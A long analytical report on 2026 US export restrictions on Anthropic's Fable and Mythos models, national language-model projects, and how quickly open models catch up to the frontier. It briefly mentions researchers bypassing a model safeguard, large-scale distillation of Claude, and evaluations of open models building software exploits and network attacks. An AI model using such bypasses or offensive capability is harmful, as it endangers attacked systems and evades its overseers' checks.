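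Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its older models kept working. The shutdown alarmed governments abroad. CEPA, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the order was meant to prevent cyberattacks but hurt defenders, who lost access to the models they were using.

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June. Three days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for his evidence and legal authority. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer sued the government.

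On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. It also lifted the requirement for Anthropic's own foreign employees, but didn't mention any exemption for Fable. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

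Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it interrupted harmless programming work more often.

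### The legal grounds

Lutnick cited a statute and a regulation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The bureau does this in private "is informed" letters, which take effect at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the bureau had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers but had never sent one this broad.

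Neither law fits the order well. Section 744.22 is about particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner. The law defines technology as something needed to develop, produce or use a controlled product, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick didn't identify any such product for the models. The bureau had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a customer use software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought it didn't already have that power.

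The Harvard Law Review essay focuses on the word "release". A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The government might reply that a rival can learn a model's abilities from enough answers, through distillation. The essay compares this to working back to source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes do that, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports.

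This legal argument is strong, but it may understate the practical risk, given the scale of distillation Anthropic has alleged. Even so, preventing distillation wouldn't require cutting off every foreigner who asks a few questions a day.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed for cyberattack tools. That would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't stop such answers.

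David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. It gave the exploit task to eight other models, including a Chinese one and its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the shutdown did nothing to keep this particular ability from foreign attackers.

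The four House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process the 2018 act sets out for identifying emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had made its own assessment of the risk.

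No court has decided who was right. The customer that sued, Legion LegalTech, had built its platform on Fable and had employees in Canada. It argued that the order went beyond the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. So the government can still make the same claim about another model.

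### The order and Anthropic's own researchers

The government was worried about people using the models, mainly for cyberattacks. The dispute did not concern how Anthropic had trained them. The company's foreign researchers lost access because the order applied by nationality, without distinguishing foreign customers from foreign engineers who had helped build the models.

The legal case was strongest against these researchers. If the law controls the model at all, an employee who works directly with the weights probably receives controlled technology, whereas an ordinary user never receives the weights. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights alone would not cover ordinary users but would cover foreign staff, possibly including people Anthropic needed to fix the fault. The company produced its new filter within the eighteen days, although its foreign employees needed a licence to use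 either model for most of that time. It isn't known how much faster the work would have gone with them.

The order did very little to contain know-how. A foreign engineer at Anthropic still knew everything she had learned from building Fable. The letter covered the two models and not training methods in general, so she could presumably still attend a meeting about how to train the next one. But she lost practice with the newest model, such as testing its weaknesses and seeing how a change in training had affected it. Missing two weeks of that practice hardly matters, though missing several years could leave her well behind her American colleagues.

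### What a lasting control on training methods would cost

A permanent version of the June order is plausible. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier discussed barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected. A stricter rule could put unpublished training methods on the control list, and a laboratory would then need a licence to explain them to many of its own engineers.

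American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. The 11 researchers Mark Zuckerberg named when he announced Meta's new laboratory in June 2025 were all immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Of the 42 American companies on a 2025 Forbes list of leading AI start-ups, 25 had at least one immigrant founder, according to the Institute for Progress's *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025).

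These figures overstate how many people would need licences, since many immigrants are now citizens or permanent residents. The 70 per cent also includes Americans who studied abroad. Laboratories don't publish their employees' immigration status, so outsiders can only guess the real number. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 700 of them foreign-born or foreign-educated, and 30 per cent of those 700 are neither citizens nor permanent residents. The rule would cover 210 people, about a fifth of the research staff.

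Each licence application covers one person, and the employer has to keep that person away from the controlled work until the bureau decides. Citizens of some partner countries might qualify for an exception. Chinese citizens would not qualify under the present exceptions, and China is the largest foreign source of elite AI researchers.

The rest of the team would suffer too, because someone who remembered an old bug, as Hugging Face's engineers did, might not be allowed to see the loss curve that would remind her of it. American laboratories would lose the use of some of their own know-how in order to keep it from spreading.

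The burden would be heaviest for young researchers, who have had the least time to get a green card. Non-US citizens earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields, according to Lawfare. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted in June that the order would lead many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Eighteen days was too short to test his prediction. A permanent rule would give these researchers a much stronger reason to leave.

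### The security case for one

The best argument for a deemed-export control is that it would apply before a foreign researcher had learned the methods. A limit on US persons comes too late for foreign researchers who have already learned them and gone home. The deemed-export control would cover British and French researchers as well as Chinese ones.

Employees also have much more access than customers do. They may use unreleased models with fewer safeguards, read the source code, or run tests that deliberately draw out information about weapons. Each laboratory now mostly decides for itself who may do these things. A licence requirement would make laboratories keep records and would back their decisions with legal penalties.

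Training methods are hard to control with such a rule, however. Export rules stop covering information once someone publishes it. A control on the clipping limit that DeepSeek left out of its R1 paper would have lasted about two months, until the DAPO team published a working value. Judgement about large training runs stays useful for longer, but a rule strict enough to stop people from learning it would have to bar them from working on those runs.

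It makes more sense to restrict access to specific things, such as raw weights and the most dangerous tests. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes doing this through technology control plans, which defence contractors and chipmakers have used for decades. Such a plan sets out who may see what, how the company screens and trains those people, and how it checks that the rules work. An AI laboratory would also need to log what employees ask its internal models, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file.

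Vetting under such a plan would depend on the job. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government lists. People who query unreleased models would also be asked about regular travel to certain countries, and about business ties and continuing contacts there. The few who could copy the weights or disable safeguards would be vetted most closely. This is better than vetting by citizenship alone, since a Canadian citizen may have closer ties to a Chinese laboratory than a Chinese citizen who has lived in California for ten years.

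California law makes such checks harder. An employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the applicant what the inquiry covers and offer a copy of the report, which is awkward if the report is about suspected espionage. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic letter said security agencies may help AI companies with vetting, and the agencies could keep sensitive findings to themselves. Vetting would not prevent a researcher who passed it from learning the work and later taking a job abroad. It would mainly protect files and dangerous outputs, which a small group could use most easily.

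### The rules in December 2026

As of December 2026, the United States has no special deemed-export control on methods of training AI models, and model weights have no entry of their own on the control list. On 19 November the Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed the 2025 rule, which it said had "never been enforced", in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That document's new controls on chips and remote computing depend mainly on where the chips are going and where the companies using them are headquartered, not on the nationality of a laboratory's engineers.

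The deemed-export rule still applies to other controlled technology, such as the design of advanced chips, and it might apply to a particular answer from a model. The limits on support for military intelligence also remain. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up only a voluntary arrangement, under which developers can give the government a new model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part, and that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models.

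A future licensing system for weights might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and argues that any such system should include free-speech protections from the start.

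## National language-model projects

The June 2026 order showed other governments that they could lose the best American models overnight, but many were already funding their own. These projects have public money, the published literature and legal access to chips. They often lack people who have trained a large model before, which makes them good cases for studying the effects of missing skill.

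CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) tracks government-backed projects outside the United States and China. The first edition, in April 2026, covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* in Consensus Drift, a newsletter by one of the index's co-authors. By August the index covered 184 projects in 67 countries (CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026). The ten biggest spenders account for about 90 per cent of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. More than three-fifths of the projects name at least one foreign partner, usually an American one (CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*).

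Many national language-model projects build data centres or collect data. Most countries that want a national model fine-tune an open-weight one on local text, but Switzerland, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India have pretrained their own.

| Model | Country | Released | Weights | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | UAE | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion |
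| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion |
| Sarvam 105B | India | early 2026 | 105 billion | 12 trillion |
| K2-Horizon (largest) | UAE | 2026 | about 375 billion | 17 trillion |
| Motif 3 | South Korea | July 2026 | 314 billion | 12.5 trillion |

### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the Apertus language models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists a core team of 17, all at the two universities, and about 70 other contributors. The team trained the larger model on up to 4,096 NVIDIA chips for about 6 million chip-hours. Renting that much computing time at the $2 an hour Hyperstack charged for older chips in 2026 would cost about $12 million, but the team used a public supercomputer and didn't pay commercial rent.

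The team adapted its training software from NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, used Mistral's tokenizer with 47 special tokens changed, and took much of its text from FineWeb-2, a multilingual dataset from Hugging Face. But it trained the weights from scratch and made its own choices about the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights to reduce errors. In a test, a model with 3 billion weights and the team's combined changes needed 30 to 40 per cent fewer training tokens than a standard Llama-type design to reach the same loss.

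The main Apertus run went surprisingly well. There were no major loss spikes, and the larger model produced an invalid loss only once, which the team blamed on hardware and fixed by returning to a checkpoint. The K2 engineers, who had more experience, needed more than forty restarts. A newcomer's run can therefore go smoothly, particularly if the design is simpler, as it was for Apertus, which uses all its weights for every token. The team had looked at mixture-of-experts designs but did not consider them safe enough to use in time.

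Inexperience may have hurt the team's results more in places where nothing visibly broke. The learning rate sets how much each correction changes the weights, and engineers normally lower it near the end of training, which makes the loss fall faster. Lowering it had this effect on the smaller Apertus model but little effect on the 70-billion-weight model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they had set the rate too low from the start, and they did not have time to work out how it should change with model size. A laboratory that had already trained a model of this size would have made a better first guess.

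They also tried to speed up the run by doing some of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision. This made training about 26 per cent faster, but the loss rose sharply after roughly 300 billion tokens, and they returned to 16-bit arithmetic.

Much of the difficulty came from the supercomputer, which had never run a job this large. A fault in the chip driver slowed some processors unpredictably, and another in the Linux kernel crashed whole machines. Two communication programs worked badly together until engineers matched their versions. The centre's staff fixed these problems with help from suppliers. These problems are not specific to language models, and a company renting a well-tested cluster might never encounter them.

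At its best speed the system processed 723 tokens a second per chip, roughly a third of the chips' theoretical capacity. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for its largest Llama 3 model, so the Swiss engineers were somewhat behind. At that speed 4,096 chips would process 15 trillion tokens in 59 days, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues think 90 days is realistic once failures and other overheads are included.

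Apertus did well among models that publish their data and code as well as their weights, especially across languages. It was far behind the frontier, partly by choice. About 40 per cent of its training text was not in English, and the text covered 1,811 languages. The team excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including copies made before the owners opted out. It also left reinforcement learning on mathematics and code for later, although DeepSeek had published its method eight months earlier. A group that wanted only the highest benchmark score would have made different choices, so a lack of skill can't explain the whole gap.

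### South Korea's contest

South Korea runs its project as an elimination contest. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage (The Korea Times, *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, 2025). The government's total budget is about $350 million, according to *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026). For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for three of the teams and spent about $45 million on data, much of it Korean books, news and broadcasts.

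The government also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. The others may have felt they had enough experience at home, since Naver, LG and SK Telecom had all pretrained language models before ChatGPT appeared. Or they may have thought the money wouldn't buy much when Meta was reportedly offering individual researchers more than $100 million.

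Two teams left the contest in January 2026, and a start-up called Motif Technologies joined. When the four remaining teams released new models in July, Motif's scored 47 on the general index run by Artificial Analysis, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG (Lee 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Meta's Muse Spark had scored 52 in April, and the best American models scored higher still.

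Motif had fewer than 30 people, had raised $17 million and had access to 768 NVIDIA B200 chips. Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million. The model uses only 13.2 billion of its 314 billion weights for each token. Its pretraining on 12.5 trillion tokens took about 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token. Apertus took nearly seven times as many.

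Motif's engineers saved a great deal of work by reading other developers' research. *Motif 3* (2026), the company's technical report, credits DeepSeek with the compressed form of attention the model builds on, Alibaba's Qwen team with a way of filtering attention's output, and Moonshot with a method for keeping attention stable during training. Motif combined these with its own designs. In a test on smaller models, its new form of attention needed 9.2 per cent fewer tokens than DeepSeek's to reach the same loss.

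Published methods didn't always work together. One example concerns attention scores, which a model calculates by comparing a "query" from one token with the "keys" of others. These scores can grow until training becomes unstable. The usual fix shrinks the query and key weights equally whenever a score passes a limit. In Motif 3, however, five sets of queries share each set of keys. In early experiments, shrinking both equally reduced the shared keys faster than training could restore them, and they fell towards zero.

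Motif's engineers shifted more of the reduction from the keys to the queries. With G sets of queries per set of keys, the keys' share became 1/(1 + √G), or about 0.31 when G is 5. To halve a score that is twice the limit, the equal split multiplies both the keys and the queries by 0.71, whereas Motif's version multiplies the keys by 0.81 and the queries by 0.62, so it shrinks the keys less.

Motif also adapted DeepSeek's design for the connections between layers. That design can multiply each layer's output by as much as two, and in a model as deep as Motif 3, the repeated amplification produced extreme values. Motif kept the limit at two early in training, then gradually lowered it to one.

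A team that only followed the papers could have run into both problems without knowing why. Diagnosing them took skill that the papers did not supply, though Motif has now published the fixes and sample code for much of its training software. The company spun out of Moreh, a Korean firm that makes software for AI infrastructure, and had already trained models with 2.6 billion and 12.7 billion weights, which is close to Hugging Face's advice to learn by training often.

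LG's experience also suggests that size brings new problems. A co-head of its research institute said the company had to make its model much larger to compete, and called the modest improvement since the first round a technical test on the way to the frontier (안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). LG had an obvious reason to present a low score that way. LG and SK Telecom both had models more than twice the size of Motif's but scored lower, so neither money nor size was enough.

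In August the ministry eliminated Motif anyway. Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, and outside experts and test users awarded the rest. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) reports that Motif came first on the Artificial Analysis part, with 11.9 points out of 25; the average was 9.48. SK Telecom did best on a Korean government benchmark that included Korean-language tasks, and LG did best with the public and the experts. The ministry said Motif's model was less usable. Artificial Analysis had found no sign that any team had systematically trained on the test questions (안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*). Motif objected to the decision.

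Kan and colleagues heard that some reviewers feared foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad, and found this puzzling because the contest requires teams to publish their technical components. The fear makes more sense if the valuable part is the staff, who could leave with what they know. Kan and colleagues think losing government support may now force Motif to move.

### What counts as training from scratch

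The contest's rules required a domestic model. Under the ministry's guidance, this meant a model whose makers did everything from design to pretraining, which excluded fine-tuned foreign models (Digital Today). But the guidelines apparently never used the words "from scratch", according to Finejin's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components*. By early January 2026, three of the five teams faced accusations of copying Chinese work.

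SK Telecom's model drew complaints that it partly resembled one of DeepSeek's. The company answered that the resemblance was in the code for running the model and was unrelated to how it had trained the weights (Digital Today).

Upstage faced the more serious charge of copying its Solar Open model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese firm Zhipu. Upstage denied this and held a public session to prove it had trained the model itself (Park 2026). Much of the argument was about cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For lists a and b it is a·b / (|a||b|). Identical lists score 1, and long lists of unrelated numbers spread evenly around zero score close to 0.

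Upstage's accuser had compared the weights that rescale signals between layers, which usually aren't centred on zero. If two teams each filled a long list with random numbers between 0.8 and 1.2, the lists would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 even though neither team copied the other. Upstage showed its training logs and intermediate checkpoints, which are much better evidence, and the accuser apologised.

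Naver's case also involved a high reported similarity, 99.5 per cent, but here the figure did reflect copying. One of its models used a vision encoder, the part that turns images into numbers, from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver didn't deny this, but said it had comparable technology of its own, had chosen Qwen's for compatibility, and had developed its core language model entirely in-house.

The ministry removed Naver in January for failing the independence requirement, while LG ranked first in that round (Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project*). An official said that, as far as he knew, Naver had not asked beforehand whether it could use the encoder (Asia Business Daily). According to Kan and colleagues, the government settled the rule only after the teams had submitted their models. The rule let teams copy a foreign architecture but required them to train every component themselves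 from fresh weights.

That rule lets anyone use published designs, which is sensible when even the strongest Chinese laboratories build on one another's papers. But it is a poor test of skill. Naver had been training language models for years, and using a borrowed encoder doesn't show that it couldn't have built its own. A much weaker team could pass by following a published recipe line by line. A team could also pass by distilling a foreign model into new weights, which would look nothing like the original's.

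### The United Arab Emirates and India

Money has not been the main obstacle for the United Arab Emirates. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the country has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi developed the country's first well-known models, the Falcon series. It trained Falcon-180B on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon.

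Falcon-180B was the highest-scoring open pretrained model on Hugging Face's leaderboard when it came out, but it was weaker than GPT-4. It beat Meta's Llama 2 by little more than a point, although training it took about four times as much computing, so the institute got less from its chips than Meta did. The choice of data may be part of the reason, since only about 3 per cent of Falcon's training text was code.

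The institute also drew on foreign expertise. Several people who built Falcon's web dataset worked for LightOn, a French company. One of them, Guilherme Penedo, later led the work at Hugging Face on FineWeb-2, a public dataset. The Swiss Apertus team trained on it and thanked him by name. What he had learned on the Emirati project could therefore help the Swiss one without a Swiss laboratory hiring him. The institute has since concentrated on smaller models, including Falcon-H1R, a reasoning model with 7 billion weights released in January 2026.

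The K2 models come from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, whose president, Eric Xing, was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2025 the university opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley, which gives it access to people who don't want to move to Abu Dhabi. K2 Think, released in September 2025, was a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, an approach that Korea's rules would have barred. The K2 Team pretrained K2-Horizon itself, and by then its engineers knew enough to automate much of the response to a failing training run.

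India began with less. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a national model and promised it 4,096 H100 chips for six months. Its founders, Pratyush Kumar and Vivek Raghavan, had doctorates from ETH Zurich and Carnegie Mellon and had worked together on Indian-language AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. In May the company released Sarvam-M, built on a Mistral model with 24 billion weights. Early in 2026 it released two models it had pretrained itself, with 30 billion and 105 billion weights.

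Fine-tuning gave Sarvam a quick way to offer something useful while it waited for chips, so starting there doesn't prove that it couldn't pretrain a model in 2025. The company also wanted to serve speakers of Indian languages, whom the leading laboratories had neglected, often by voice. Woodward and Rogoyski say India aims to make its models useful in services such as health and education, and isn't trying to match the frontier.

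### Which shortage explains the gaps

Computing power is the most obvious difference between these projects and the frontier. The largest models from the leading American laboratories probably took more than 10^26 operations to train. Apertus used about a fifteenth of that number and Motif 3 about a hundredth. No amount of skill is likely to make up all of that difference, and none of the four countries can yet give its engineers practice at that scale.

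Access to chips doesn't explain the differences between the projects well. Motif beat SK Telecom, which had enough chips to rent some to the government. It also scored far higher than Apertus while using less computation. Skill is the most likely reason for Motif's lead over the larger Korean companies, although they may have focused more on Korean-language tasks and ordinary users. Skill is less clearly the reason for its lead over Apertus, because Motif finished almost a year later, when more methods were public, and had different aims from the Swiss team.

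For Apertus, those aims and the short schedule seem to matter most, followed by lack of experience with large models. Falcon-180B had plenty of money and chips, so its modest lead over Llama 2 suggests that data and skill held it back. For Sarvam, a shortage of chips and money is the simplest explanation, but there is little public evidence about its training problems.

Projects in four countries can't settle the matter, because they differ in date, budget, language, legal limits and purpose, and describe their failures in very different detail. A team that publishes every training restart will look less skilled than one that doesn't. Korea comes closest to a controlled comparison because its teams competed under the same rules and released their models in the same month, but they had different chips and staff.

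The next round of South Korea's contest may help show whether the companies lack computing power or know-how. The ministry plans to give LG, SK Telecom and Upstage about 1,000 advanced chips each for six months, and two winners are due in early 2027 (박 (2026), in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*). If the extra chips let all three easily surpass Motif 3, which cost about $15 million, a shortage of computing power was probably holding them back. If they still struggle to match it, the problem is more likely to be know-how.

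### Can a state train its own frontier model?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most states can control how they run AI but can't train frontier models. A government can buy enough hardware to run open-weight or licensed models on its own territory for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. It can fine-tune a model for a national language for less than $10 million. It would also need people who can test and adapt models, which would cost tens of millions a year. This capacity would protect important services if a foreign supplier cut off access, as Anthropic had to in June.

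Training is different because the resources needed to match frontier models keep growing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI's finding that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that trend continues, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, the British supercomputer on which a group of companies is building a national model, draws about 5 megawatts.

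They accept that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, so a determined state can always build last year's model. But they argue that keeping up would also require the leading laboratories' accumulated know-how, "which money alone does not buy", and more researchers than a country without an AI industry can hire. The cost figures support the first part of their case well but offer much less evidence for the claim about know-how. Meta's recovery after its hiring in 2025 suggests that a very large sum can buy quite a lot of it.

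Kan and colleagues' account of Motif is the best answer to them. If fewer than 30 people can train the best open model from outside China for about $15 million in computing, every major state can afford to do the same and doesn't need a large workforce. Motif beat open models from NVIDIA and from Thinking Machines, an American start-up that had raised $2 billion.

This challenges the idea that a country needs thousands of specialists. It is a weaker challenge to Woodward and Rogoyski's main conclusion, because Motif 3 was still behind the best closed models, which fits their remark about last year's model. How much the gap matters depends on the purpose. Last year's model may be good enough for translating official documents or sorting through security logs, but it could leave a country exposed to attackers who have a better one.

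Not every country can copy Motif. South Korea already had three companies that had pretrained language models, and Motif came out of a firm that understood AI hardware. A state with money but no such firms would first have to find its own 30 people, and a less capable team might have spent the $15 million without working out why the keys were shrinking. The $15 million also excludes the cost of the research that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had published. If those companies stopped publishing, a similar project would have to do much more of that research itself.

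## The argument that frontier capability will spread regardless

Motif could train its model with fewer than 30 people partly because larger laboratories had published so much of their research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects this kind of catching up to continue whatever the United States does. He argued in June 2026 that restrictions on American models and chips can delay the spread of advanced AI by a few months at most. If he is right, neither secrecy nor tacit know-how is much of a barrier, and governments should plan for capable models to be widely available.

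### Kapoor and Narayanan's premises

Kapoor argues mainly that there is "no secret sauce" for training advanced models. He says developers understand the main techniques well, and rivals can guess a laboratory's plans from its job advertisements and those of its suppliers. He also thinks American observers give Chinese companies too little credit for their own improvements to training. Once one developer shows that something can be done, others know it is worth trying. Kapoor compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after Roger Bannister first did in 1954.

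He also argues that there are ways around restrictions. American companies hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic has shut out Chinese customers, yet the gap between closed and open-weight models has not grown. Developers can also make a model more useful without another large training run. They can fine-tune it, let it work longer on each problem, or improve its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and keep track of a task. Even if new open-weight models were banned, people could therefore keep making the existing ones more useful.

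Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan make a related case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for a bomb, so rival states can match the frontier within months. A government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, then remote access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

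Proponents of this argument accept some controls. They call limits on chip exports a modest measure that may help a country keep its lead, but a poor way to stop a capability from becoming widely available. They would use the months before it spreads to build resilience, for example by paying experts to find software flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers do.

### Well understood by whom?

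The claim about secret sauce holds up well for experienced laboratories. The DAPO team took about two months to find what DeepSeek had left out of its paper, and Motif fixed published methods that did not work together.

Meta is a harder case for Kapoor. In 2025 it had the chips and the published papers but still had to hire rivals' researchers to recover from Llama 4, so well-understood techniques were not enough. But the recovery took only about nine months, which shows that a very rich firm could acquire what it lacked in under a year. The case therefore fits Kapoor's conclusion that catching up takes months better than his premise that well-understood techniques are enough to do it.

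Some evidence also supports the four-minute-mile argument, that seeing something done helps others do it. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. OpenAI had hidden its models' full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have trained on it. But DeepSeek may already have been working on something similar, and it had the staff and chips to act on what it saw. Very few of the others who saw the same demonstration matched it that quickly.

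Kapoor's point about distillation is weaker. He says the defences against it don't work, and the later allegations of nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude suggest that he was right. But if Chinese laboratories kept copying answers the whole time, a stable gap shows that leaky defences made little difference, not what would happen if the laboratories had to stop. Z.AI's delay with GLM-5.5, which one person attributed partly to better safeguards, suggests that effective defences would slow the laboratories at least somewhat.

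### Four months behind, or seven

Kapoor's conclusion depends on the lag between closed models and the best models that anyone can download. Epoch AI measures this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

In October 2025 Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models took to reach each level of the index after the best closed model did. Since January 2023, the lag had averaged 3.5 months (plausible range 1.1 to 5.3), but it varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was level with the best closed model for a while in 2024.

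In May 2026 Epoch AI used a different method and estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the leading model on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. To allow for noise, they resampled the benchmark scores many times and treated the open model as level if it won in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

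This is a generous test, because an open model could lose in 94 samples out of 100 and still count as having caught up. When the researchers required it to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months. They also say the true gap may be larger, since the leading closed laboratories don't release everything they have and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers aim more at the public ones. The estimate rose from three months to four, but the method changed too, so the rise is poor evidence that the gap widened.

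The pace of the frontier provides another check on the figure. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average in early 2026, which at that rate is a lag of about seven months (8 ÷ 14 of a year). Just Security also gives an average lag of seven months since 2023, but for Chinese models behind American ones.

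Hacking ability is worth measuring separately because it is one of the main reasons governments worry about the lag. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts them 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models of early and mid-2025. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on 70 short tasks, but only a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on a separate index of hacking ability.

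| Estimate | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | about 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, early 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, two open models | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

All four estimates support Kapoor's "few months". But a lag of a few months can still mean a big difference in capability. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged GLM-5.2 to be significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Both institutes can be right, because the closed models had improved so quickly.

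### Kimi K3 and the value of repeated attempts

The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot released its weights. One benchmark, ExploitBench, tested whether models could build working attacks on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, the most serious outcome, which the best closed models achieved for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

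The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the leading American models to between steps 28 and 29. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven out of ten.

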